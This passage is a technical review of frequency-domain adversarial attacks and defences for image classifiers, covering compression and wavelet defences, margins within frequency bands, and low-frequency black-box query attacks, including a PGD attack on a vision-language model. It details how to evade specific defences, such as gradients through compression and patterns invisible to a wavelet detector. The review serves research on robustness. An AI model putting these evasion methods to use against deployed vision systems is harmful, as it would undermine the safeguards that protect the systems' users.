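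Liu and colleagues first tested six attacks that did not take the defence into account. On average, the classifier got 3.5% of attacked images right with no defence, 21% with ordinary JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the one-pass version and 91% with the two-pass version. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%. The two-pass version did not improve on the one-pass version against Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts and so produces large coefficients.

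An attacker who knows about the compression has to include it in the search for a perturbation. Rounding has no useful gradient, so AdvDrop replaced it with a smooth curve. BPDA runs the real compression to get the model's answer but computes the gradient through a simpler substitute. The substitute can even assume that compression changes nothing, which is correct on average when the coefficients are evenly spread. The search finds perturbations that survive in practice, but they are not guaranteed to survive a different quantisation table.

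Liu and colleagues tested the one-pass version against BPDA on a different network:

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 74% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 45% | 61% |
| Feature Distillation, original table | 10% | 77% |
| Feature Distillation, entries doubled | 42% | 76% |
| Feature Distillation, entries tripled | 60% | 74% |

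With the original table, the defence stopped few of these attacks. Like Dompteur, it became much stronger only when it removed more of the signal than it originally did. Tripling the table's entries reduced clean accuracy only slightly, an improvement on ordinary JPEG. The paper's best results come from the two-pass version, but it does not report testing that version with BPDA.

Feature Distillation did worse in a later test. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* added it to a person detector already trained on attacked images, then attacked the combination with a simplified gradient. Averaged over six attacks, the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100%, was 49.1% with Feature Distillation and 53.6% without it. Four of the attacks used conspicuous patches or clothing patterns, which Feature Distillation was not designed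 to stop. But it also lowered the score by 9 to 10 points on the two attacks that made small pixel changes.

### Separating a sparse perturbation from an image

A defender can also try to reconstruct the original image. Natural images are nearly sparse in the DCT, meaning that a few coefficients contain most of their energy, and some perturbations change only a few pixels. Because a nonzero signal can't be very sparse in both the DCT and pixel domains, the defender may be able to separate the perturbation from the image.

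Suppose the defender receives y = x + e, where x has at most k nonzero coefficients and e changes at most t pixels. If a different pair x′ and e′ that meets the same conditions also added up to y, then x − x′ would equal e′ − e, and this difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and 2t nonzero pixels. The limit from the previous section rules this out if 4kt < 1/μ², where μ is the largest entry in any pattern, so only one pair is possible, however large the pixel changes are.

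Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, prove that a simple algorithm finds approximately the right pair. It starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two updates:

1. Subtract the estimated perturbation from y and keep the k largest coefficients of the result. They form the new estimate of the image.
2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from y and keep the t largest pixel differences. They form the new estimate of the perturbation.

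The theorem allows the image to be only approximately sparse. Let r be the L2 length of everything outside the image's k largest coefficients, and n the number of pixels. After enough rounds, the error in the recovered list of k coefficients is at most

C · √(kt/n) · r

in L2 length, for some constant C. The error in any single coefficient is at most a constant times √(t/n) · r. If the image is exactly sparse, r is zero and the algorithm approaches the true image as closely as the defender likes.

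The theorem has three main assumptions. The basis must be orthonormal, with no entry larger than a constant times 1/√n, which holds for the Fourier transform and the DCT. The perturbation must change at most t pixels, but it can change them by any amount and in any positions. The product k · t must be at most a small fraction of n.

Bafna and colleagues tested the method on 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They kept 40 coefficients for digits and 35 for clothing, and trained the classifiers on images reduced in the same way. One attack, JSMA, could change up to a fixed number of pixels. The number of pixels changed by Carlini and Wagner's attack varied from image to image, and the researchers gave that number to the defence.

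| Images and attack | Original accuracy | Under attack | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Digits, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Clothing, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Clothing, JSMA, 55 pixels | 88.5% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| Digits, Carlini and Wagner | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Clothing, Carlini and Wagner | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |

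The theorem does not cover these experiments. On an image of this size, the constants in the proof require k · t to be at most about 3 for Fourier waves and less than 1 for the DCT, but 40 coefficients and 55 pixels give a product of 2,200. Even the simpler argument that only one pair is possible requires k · t to be below 49 for the DCT, so with 40 coefficients it covers only one changed pixel. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm can still work at much larger values of k · t if the attacker isn't trying to exploit the lack of a guarantee there.

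Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who would reverse-engineer the defence, but thought it unclear how such an attack would work because they regarded the algorithm as non-differentiable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that an attacker can compute gradients through the whole procedure. When the search included the recovery steps, Carlini and Wagner's attack on the digit classifier had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier. The defence therefore gave no measurable protection against an attacker who knew about it. The same paper notes that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit, so high accuracy against a strong attack that changes 55 pixels was never plausible.

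The theorem also gives no protection against a perturbation that is sparse in the defender's own basis. If the image and the perturbation together have at most k nonzero DCT coefficients, their sum is itself a sparse image, so the algorithm returns it unchanged. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (2019) extends the theory to perturbations with an L2 or L∞ budget. Such a budget can limit how far the recovered image is from the original, but no algorithm can tell whether a sparse image is the original or a slightly perturbed version that is also sparse.

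### Wavelet defences in 2025 and 2026

*Trans-defense* (2025) trains a neural network to remove perturbations, then retrains the classifier on the cleaned images. The network receives the image and its wavelet coefficients at three scales. The paper found that attacks damage fine wavelet detail most, but deleting this detail would also reduce accuracy on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on denoised images was 83% to 84% under four standard gradient attacks, compared with 92% on clean images with no defence. Without the retraining, accuracy was between 69% and 75%. The paper reports no test against an attacker who knew about the denoiser. Since the denoiser is a neural network, such an attacker could include it in the gradient calculation, as happened with sparse recovery.

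The 2026 person-detection study tested its own defence, ASD, against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. ASD targets printed patches and clothing patterns that hide people from a detector. It converts the image to greyscale, computes Haar wavelet coefficients at three levels, and blurs any region where the coefficients are unusually large. A detector trained on small pixel perturbations then processes the blurred image.

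The researchers designed three attacks on ASD. One computed gradients through the blurring, another added a penalty for large wavelet coefficients, and a third restricted the patch to such low contrast that ASD would not detect it. The detector's average precision on one kind of patch was:

| Attack | ASD with an ordinary detector | ASD with the specially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
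| Penalty on wavelet coefficients | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Low contrast | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Low contrast worked best against the ordinary detector, but it also weakened the patch enough for the specially trained detector to cope. Over four kinds of patches and clothing patterns, ASD combined with the specially trained detector averaged 68.7%, compared with 33.4% for that detector alone. ASD made almost no difference on the two attacks with small pixel changes, so the protection there came from the training.

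The study's proof shows that small pixel changes produce small wavelet coefficients. It doesn't support the study's claim that small wavelet coefficients force the pixel changes to be small. A uniform change in brightness of any size has no wavelet detail. An attacker who keeps the perturbation constant on each aligned 8 by 8 square leaves all three levels of Haar detail unchanged, and ASD would blur the same regions as before.

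The greyscale step leaves another gap, because an attacker can change red, green and blue so that their weighted sum stays the same at every pixel. This constraint is one linear equation per pixel, so two of the three colour values remain free, and ASD cannot detect the resulting pattern at any level of detail. The penalty attack could in principle have found patterns of either kind, but the study reports no attack that constructed them deliberately. Such patterns might also fail to fool the specially trained detector. On printed clothing, the attacker would have trouble keeping the squares aligned with the camera's pixels or the colours equally bright under changing light.

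## How much strength does an attack lose when confined to part of the spectrum?

An attacker who stays within a frequency band may need a perturbation that is slightly larger or many times larger, depending on how much of the model's sensitivity lies in that band. Many image classifiers can be fooled by low-frequency perturbations much smaller than the high-frequency ones needed. This pattern comes mainly from the training data, and changing the training method can change it.

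Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measure the cost with the margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's answer. For a set S of allowed perturbations,

margin in S = min ‖δ‖₂ such that δ is in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where F(x) is the model's answer for the input x. Restricting S can never make the margin smaller, because an unrestricted attacker can also use every perturbation in S.

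As in the earlier four-sample example, suppose a linear model has gradient w and a score s above the threshold. Its margin within a band is s/‖Pw‖, where P removes everything outside the band. If the band contains a share p of the squared length of w, confining the attack to the band multiplies the margin by 1/√p. For the two slow patterns in that example, p is 2/3 and the factor is 1.22.

### A random subspace as a baseline

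Suppose the attacker may use only k dimensions, chosen at random from n. One way to choose them is to draw a random orthonormal basis for the whole space and keep its first k patterns. The squared coefficients of w in this basis add up to ‖w‖². No pattern is special, so each squared coefficient is ‖w‖²/n on average, and the k patterns together contain a share of about k/n. The margin is then about

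√(n/k) × the unrestricted margin.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this result from linear to nonlinear classifiers.

Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack searches 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64. Restricting an attack to a random subspace of that size would make the shortest successful perturbation eight times as long. If the unrestricted length is 0.16, the average that *Walking on the Edge* reported for one photograph classifier before rounding pixel values, the restricted length is about 1.3. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 12.2, so even an arbitrary restriction of this size may leave the budget well above what the attacker needs.

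Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and a network with ten hidden layers. The median margins were:

| Allowed directions | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that separates the classes | 2.49 | 2.50 |
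| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 12.1 | 27.9 |
| All 99 noise directions | 38.3 | 12.4 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 193 | 102 |

The formula predicts about 14.4 for the second row. The linear model's margin is close to that, but the network's is nearly twice as large. With only three dimensions, the share of w in the subspace varies a lot between draws, so the gap could be due to chance, the network's curved boundary, or both. The last row shows how much worse a subspace can be if it misses the one direction that matters.

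### Frequency bands are not random subspaces

A frequency band can be much better or much worse for the attacker than a random subspace of the same size. A random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions weakens the attack by a factor of about 8. A band with one in 64 of the patterns weakens it by a factor of only 2 if the band contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, but by a factor of 100 if it contains a ten-thousandth.

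To measure this on real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restricted DeepFool to one block of DCT patterns at a time, from the coarsest to the finest. They omitted clipping because they wanted to measure distances, not produce valid images. On ImageNet, each block was 16 by 16 coefficients. If each colour channel can change separately, such a block contains 1/196 of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would multiply the margin by 14.

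Networks trained on MNIST digits and on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across the spectrum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing the DCT with a random orthonormal basis made the margins about the same in every block. The DCT reveals differences in margin because its patterns line up fairly well with the features the networks use.

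### The vulnerable frequencies follow the data

A convolutional network's architecture might make it sensitive to low frequencies, whatever its training images contain. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's DCT coefficients in both directions, so that the coarsest and finest patterns swapped coefficients, and trained new networks on the resulting images. The reordering loses no information and preserves L2 lengths.

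The networks still learned, reaching 99.34% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.35% on the original digits, and 68.12% on ImageNet, compared with 76.15%. The researchers stopped the ImageNet training early to save computation. On both datasets the margins also flipped, with the small ones now at high frequencies. The new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones, so architecture or training may still have some influence.

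The result for CIFAR-10 was unclear at first because the margins were nearly even, so they would look much the same whether or not they flipped. It became clear only after adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced uneven margins. These flipped with the data.

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 by 16 DCT coefficients of each 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on these filtered images became almost insensitive to high frequencies but still classified 89.67% of ordinary test images correctly. A few extra rounds of training on the filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on ordinary images.

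This looks like a cheap defence, but it only makes the attacker change bands. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images from which a Fourier filter had removed the high frequencies, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on low-frequency images | Accuracy under PGD |
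|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.43% | 46.71% | 0% |
| Low-frequency images | 92.03% | 91.45% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 81.98% | 78.63% | 51.69% |

The second and third networks both rely mainly on low frequencies, but only the third resists the attack. A linear model shows why removing one band's influence may help little. If the gradient's squared length is split equally between the lower and upper halves of the spectrum, removing all sensitivity to the upper half increases the unrestricted margin by a factor of only √2.

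### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the spectrum of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, and that these examples are neither high- nor low-frequency. Many researchers have assumed that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. The paper traces this belief to the fact that people can't see the perturbations, which suggested fine detail, and to some early success with defences that blur or compress images.

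Part of the dispute is about what "high-frequency" means. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, computed PGD perturbations for an ordinary network and averaged their Fourier spectra. They describe the result both as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are and as uniform across frequencies. These descriptions are compatible because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies is stronger relative to the image at high frequencies than at low ones.

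A flat spectrum also puts most of its energy into fine patterns because there are more of them. If "low" means the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, only a quarter of an image's DCT patterns are low. The rest are high, and they hold three quarters of a flat perturbation's energy.

Zhang and colleagues combined a coarse band with two bands of finer detail in their wavelet-packet attack. They chose these bands after comparing clean and attacked images band by band. Across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, the clean and attacked images differed most in the finer parts of the low-frequency range. This measure is also relative, because the same perturbation changes a band more noticeably if the image has little energy there. Using other wavelets or splitting the bands further did not completely separate the perturbation from the image.

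A more direct test is to filter a finished perturbation and measure how much each part lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues did this with equal numbers of low and high frequencies. The high-frequency part lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10. The low-frequency part lowered it more on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size but belong to 100 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger. They conclude that a perturbation's spectrum depends on the model as well as the data, because training on low-frequency images moved the perturbations into low frequencies.

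For a linear model, the spectrum of the shortest unrestricted perturbation determines how much longer a perturbation confined to a band must be. The unrestricted perturbation points along the gradient, so the share of its energy in a band is p. If that share is 1%, an attacker confined to the band needs a perturbation ten times as long. Networks are only roughly linear over short distances, and L∞ attacks take the sign of the gradient, which adds other frequencies. The spectrum of a PGD perturbation is therefore a rough guide to the margins.

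Removing high frequencies does not make a model safe, even if they contain most of a perturbation's energy. Yin and colleagues added single Fourier waves with a fixed L2 norm to images, without using any gradient. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. On ImageNet, some waves with norm 15.7 reduced accuracy below 30%. An attacker who searches within the low band should do better than these fixed waves, so blurring and JPEG compression leave many effective perturbations available.

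Networks have a reason to be sensitive throughout the spectrum, because both ends of it help them classify ordinary photographs. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered images and got over 30% accuracy when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only fine detail that people can barely see remained.

### Low frequencies and defended models

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether low-frequency attacks work well because of the frequencies themselves or because the search has fewer dimensions. They compared four equal-sized sets of DCT coefficients: low, middle, high and randomly chosen. In one comparison, each set contained 128² of the 299² coefficients in a colour channel, or 18.3%. Confining an attack to a random subspace of that size would increase the L2 margin by a factor of 2.3.

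The attacks had an L∞ budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when they aimed at a particular wrong class. The low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks throughout, so having fewer dimensions cannot explain its success. Its performance relative to the unrestricted attack depended on the model:

- Against NASNet, a network without defences, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one.
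- Against an adversarially trained network, it did better after one step and about as well after ten. With ten steps towards a chosen class, it also did better.
- Against four leading entries from a 2017 defence competition, which process the image before an adversarially trained network receives it, the low-frequency attack did much better. The winning entry, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against it.

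When the restricted attack does better, the reason is a better search, not a smaller margin, as with AudioFool. The low-frequency attack succeeded about as often against the defended networks as against the undefended one. Adversarial training therefore reduced the vulnerability mostly outside the low band. The perturbations were visible at a budget of 16/255, so this weakness matters less to a defender concerned only with invisible attacks.

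Other measurements of adversarially trained networks show a consistent frequency profile. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that these networks had larger margins than ordinary ones, with the biggest increase at high frequencies on all three datasets. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for such a network are concentrated at low frequencies, much as natural images are.

The cause of this profile is less clear. Sharma and colleagues suggest that low-frequency robustness may be inherently difficult, or that adversarial training may rarely use low-frequency perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the evidence is against the second explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training perturbations had nearly all their energy at low frequencies, yet margins grew most at high frequencies. They argue that small changes to training images can hide a feature from the network, making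 the network insensitive in directions that the perturbations barely affect.

Sharma and colleagues saw no advantage from low-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest that 32×32-pixel images are too small to have a rich spectrum, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have much larger margins at high frequencies. A simpler explanation may be that ordinary attacks on these networks already find low-frequency perturbations, so confining the search to low frequencies changes little.

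The same profile affects accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Image | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
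| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies, while noise and blur affect high ones much more. The 17-point drop for fog is evidence of a low-frequency weakness. The 5-point drop for contrast is weaker evidence, because accuracy on undamaged images fell by 9 points.

### Vision-language models and brain-guided networks

More recent models are also vulnerable in both bands. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 400 multiple-choice questions and an L∞ budget of 8/255:

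| Attack | Success rate | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on all frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| PGD on low frequencies | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| PGD on high frequencies | 82.25% | 94.75% |

With 400 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The test shows that neither band is safe at this budget, but the margins could still differ. Both attacks would succeed even if a low-frequency perturbation needed a tenth of the budget and a high-frequency one needed half.

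The perturbations were also not confined exactly to their bands, because each step clipped them after filtering, but plots of the finished perturbations show that they stayed mostly in the intended range. In the same study, random noise at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255 changed about half of the answers, whether it contained low frequencies, high frequencies or both. Some answers may therefore have changed under attack because the model was easily disturbed anyway.

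Wani and colleagues use these results to reject the idea that such models depend mainly on coarse shapes. They also removed frequencies from the images step by step. Removing either end of the spectrum gradually weakened the model's preference for its original answers and eventually changed them.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a network's use of particular frequencies causes its robustness. They started with networks trained both to classify photographs and to match brain activity recorded from people looking at pictures. Each network matched one of seven areas of the visual system. Earlier work had found that matching areas later in visual processing made networks more robust.

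Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD and took the share of the perturbation's energy in each band as a measure of how much the network relied on that band. They then compared these shares with robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was strong in several bands:

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
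|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

People depend most on the band from 28 to 56 cycles when they recognise objects. If reliance on this band made networks robust, training them to use it should help. Shao and colleagues scrambled the Fourier phases outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which destroys the structure outside the band but keeps the strength of each frequency. Networks trained this way relied more on the chosen band.

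Changing which frequencies the networks relied on did not make them much more robust. Steering them towards the 28–56 band made them less robust, and the stronger version of the training reduced robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies helped a little at most, even though it shifted their reliance much further than brain guidance had. Steering them towards both bands made them less robust than ordinary training did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' frequency profile is mostly a by-product of what they learn from brain data. The experiments used one small architecture and 50 ImageNet classes. They changed only the training images, so a network with built-in frequency limits might behave differently.

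The linear formula helps to explain how robustness can change while reliance stays the same. If every entry of w shrinks to a tenth of its value while the score stays equally far above the threshold, every margin becomes ten times as long. The perturbation's spectrum doesn't change, because it depends only on the direction of w.

### What a defender can conclude from one band

A large margin in one band means that perturbations within that band must be long. It sets no minimum for perturbations in other bands or for those that combine several. In a linear model, margins in bands that together make up the whole spectrum satisfy

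1/M² = 1/M₁² + 1/M₂² + … + 1/M_R²

where M is the unrestricted margin and M₁ to M_R are the margins in the R bands. If a defender splits the spectrum into 196 bands and finds a margin of 14 in every one, a perturbation of length 1 spread over all of them still succeeds. The smallest band margin can therefore overstate the model's robustness by a factor of up to √R.

The formula also limits how robust a linear model can be to attacks in both bands when the spectrum is split in two. At least one band's margin is at most √2 times the unrestricted margin. If the high-frequency margin is ten times the unrestricted margin, the low-frequency margin is only about 0.5% larger than the unrestricted margin.

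A defender can turn robustness in one band into full L2 robustness by using an ideal filter P. If the model receives only Px, a perturbation δ reaches it as Pδ, which is never longer than δ. The filtered system's margin then equals the model's margin in the band that the filter keeps, measured at the filtered image. But networks tend to have large margins at frequencies from which they use little information. Keeping only those frequencies would remove most of the information an existing classifier uses, and retraining it would make it sensitive to them. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from MNIST, a network still learned to classify 98.71% of the filtered digits correctly, using high-frequency features that ordinary MNIST networks mostly ignore.

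DeepFool can overestimate the margin because the perturbation it finds may not be the shortest one that works. A test with random noise is even weaker. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, it became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

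## Does another basis make attacks easier to find or better at transferring?

Keeping only low-frequency patterns makes attacks easier to find when the attacker sees a model's outputs but not its gradients. Between 2018 and 2020, attacks on image classifiers needed roughly 30% to 70% fewer queries with this restriction. Restricting the search to an equally large set of random directions saves no queries, so the benefit comes from the low frequencies rather than the smaller search. The evidence on transfer is weaker. In 2026, an attack built on a Gabor frame transferred far better than two other attacks, but the published comparison can't show whether the frame was the reason.

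### Why fewer directions can save queries

An attacker with access to the gradients can calculate at once how the model's confidence changes with every pixel value. Without them, the attacker has to change the image slightly in one direction, query the model and see how its confidence changes, then repeat this for each direction. At about one query per direction, measuring the whole gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 150,528 queries. Restricting the measurement to the 2,352 lowest-frequency DCT patterns reduces this to about 2,352.

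The shorter list helps only if it contains enough of the gradient. For a linear model with gradient w, the average squared slope over all n patterns is ‖w‖²/n in every orthonormal basis. If the attacker keeps k patterns that contain a share p of ‖w‖², the average squared slope becomes p‖w‖²/k. The typical slope therefore changes by a factor of

√(p · n/k).

If 1/64 of the patterns together contain a quarter of the squared length, this factor is 4 and a typical query moves the score four times as far, but the shortest successful perturbation becomes 1/√p = 2 times as long. A random subspace contains only about k/n of the squared length, so the factor is about 1 and a typical query moves the score no farther than before.

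Guo and colleagues measured how much longer the perturbations become by running Carlini and Wagner's attack, with full gradients, on a ResNet-50 classifier. The lengths below follow from their average squared errors:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Coefficients | Success | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| One eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| One sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
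| One thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

When restricted to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack always worked, and its perturbations were 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack, compared with the eight times expected for a random subspace of the same size. If the network were linear, this low band would contain about 40% of the gradient's squared length, and a typical direction in it would be five times as steep as a typical direction in the whole space.

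Random noise was also more effective at low frequencies. At a given length, noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction changed the network's answer most often, and noise spread over all frequencies changed it least often.

### Low-frequency searches from 2018 to 2020

Guo and colleagues modified two existing attacks to draw their noise from low-frequency DCT patterns. The boundary attack needs only the model's final answer. It starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The NES attack needs a score from the model. It estimates the gradient by querying the model on many noisy copies of the image and averaging the noise, weighted by the loss.

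A year later, Guo, Gardner and colleagues tried low-frequency patterns in SimBA, their attack that adds or subtracts one pattern at a time. The median numbers of queries on ImageNet photographs were:

| Attack | Goal | Searching pixels | Searching low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Any wrong answer | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES | A chosen class | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| SimBA | Any wrong answer | 944 | 582 |
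| SimBA | A chosen class | 7,038 | 4,854 |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the attacks receive different information and stop at different perturbation sizes. The boundary attack, for example, counted as successful once the typical pixel change had fallen to about 8 grey levels.

Part of the boundary attack's saving is unrelated to frequency. The original version makes two queries per step, while the low-frequency version makes only one because it uses a fixed noise size. Measured in steps, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, so the saving is closer to a factor of two than of four. The boundary attack chose a band for each image by trying several in parallel and dropping the worst, and NES kept half the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the coefficients, so neither of these 2018 attacks used a fixed 1/64 of the dimensions.

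SimBA gives a cleaner comparison because only the patterns differ. Either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the model's confidence in the right answer for 98% of the low-frequency patterns, compared with 73% of single pixel values. The search needs about 1.45 queries per step, so 582 queries correspond to roughly 400 steps of size 0.2 and a perturbation of length at most 4. They would have cost less than a dollar at Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 image-recognition queries.

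Restricting SimBA to low frequencies also made some attacks fail. In attacks aimed at a chosen class, the pixel version succeeded on every image, while the low-frequency version still failed on about 2.5% of them after 60,000 queries. Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency band separately for each image.

Low frequencies helped most against defences that process the image before classification. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reached its usual target size, on average, within 30,000 queries, using no information about which defence was in place. Both defences round away small, fine changes, which hides the effect of each step from an attack that searches by small random steps.

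Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, describe a similar restriction in terms of compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a sparse signal from a few measurements. They assume that a good perturbation has few nonzero DCT coefficients, nearly all at low frequencies. Their "sensing matrix" A, which they simplify until its rows are just the low-frequency DCT patterns, turns a short list of numbers z into a perturbation Aᵀz. But the attack never reconstructs anything from measurements, and the allowed perturbations are of the same kind as in the 2018 work, with 1,500 to 4,000 coefficients depending on the network.

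Their study includes the control that the earlier ones lacked. They gave NES a random projection in place of the low-frequency one and counted successes within 2,000 queries on 1,000 images:

| Directions that NES searches | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| A random subspace | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
| Low-frequency DCT patterns | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |

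The random subspace made almost no difference, as the slope formula predicts.

The attack that Li and colleagues built on this projection changes all the coefficients at once, each by −0.01, 0 or +0.01. For each coefficient, it counts how often each choice has lowered the loss and favours the choices that worked. If failed attacks count as 2,000 queries, it averaged 668 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 779 for low-frequency SimBA. The averages were 548 and 722 on VGG-16, and 1,051 and 1,181 on Inception V3. It succeeded slightly less often than SimBA on ResNet-50 and slightly more often on the other two. Without the counts, it needed 790 queries on ResNet-50, so the reduction there came from the counts and not from the basis.

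Li and colleagues also found that, with full gradients, their low-frequency attack produced perturbations about half as long as the unrestricted attack did, for example 2.06 instead of 4.03 on ResNet-50. This seems to contradict the longer perturbations in the 2018 measurements, but the unrestricted attack could have used the same short perturbations. The difference therefore reflects a poor unrestricted search, as with AudioFool.

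### Directions taken from another model

Choosing low frequencies is a general guess about where models are sensitive. An attacker who has a similar model can compute a more specific guess. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the target shares its early layers with a public reference model. These layers turn an image into a list of features, and their Jacobian J describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels.

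The attacker does not know how the target uses the features. If every possibility is equally likely, the average squared slope along a unit direction q is proportional to ‖Jq‖². The best directions are therefore those that move the features most, which are the leading right singular vectors of J. If one direction moves the features three times as far as another, its typical slope is three times as steep. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no other set of as many directions (perpendicular in feature space) gives a larger expected change for the same L2 length. They then use these directions in SimBA instead of DCT patterns.

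The theorem holds only to the extent that the two models share features. The directions also depend on the image, and the attack recomputes them as the image changes. An attacker who uses them loses any guarantee about frequency, because a singular vector of J can contain every frequency.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, learn one set of directions for all images. They compute gradients of a reference network on 9,000 images and use explanation methods to emphasise the parts that matter most to the network's decisions. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Its second half, the decoder, becomes the synthesis map. An existing attack draws short random lists, decodes them into image-sized directions and tries those directions.

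They justify this with a proof that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank". For a model with C classes, every gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the C rows of the model's Jacobian, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. The proof holds for one image at one step of the attack, but the Jacobian changes with the image and after every step, so only experiments, not this proof, can show that one small subspace works for many images.

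Most of the experiments used attacks that see only the model's final answer. With HopSkipJump, a successor to the boundary attack, the median lengths of the perturbations were:

| Target | Original attack | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| Car models, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |

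The improvement was largest for birds. To fool the bird classifier on a third of the images with perturbations no longer than 2, the original attack needed about 10,000 queries and the new one fewer than 1,000. The reference images don't have to resemble the target's images. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median perturbation length was about 0.75 with directions learned from photographs of faces, 0.58 with directions learned from ImageNet, and 1.81 with the original attack.

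Liu and colleagues also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary most and which span a linear subspace. The attack using these directions did about as well as the original attack and much worse than the one using the autoencoder. Liu and colleagues conclude that the important structure is nonlinear.

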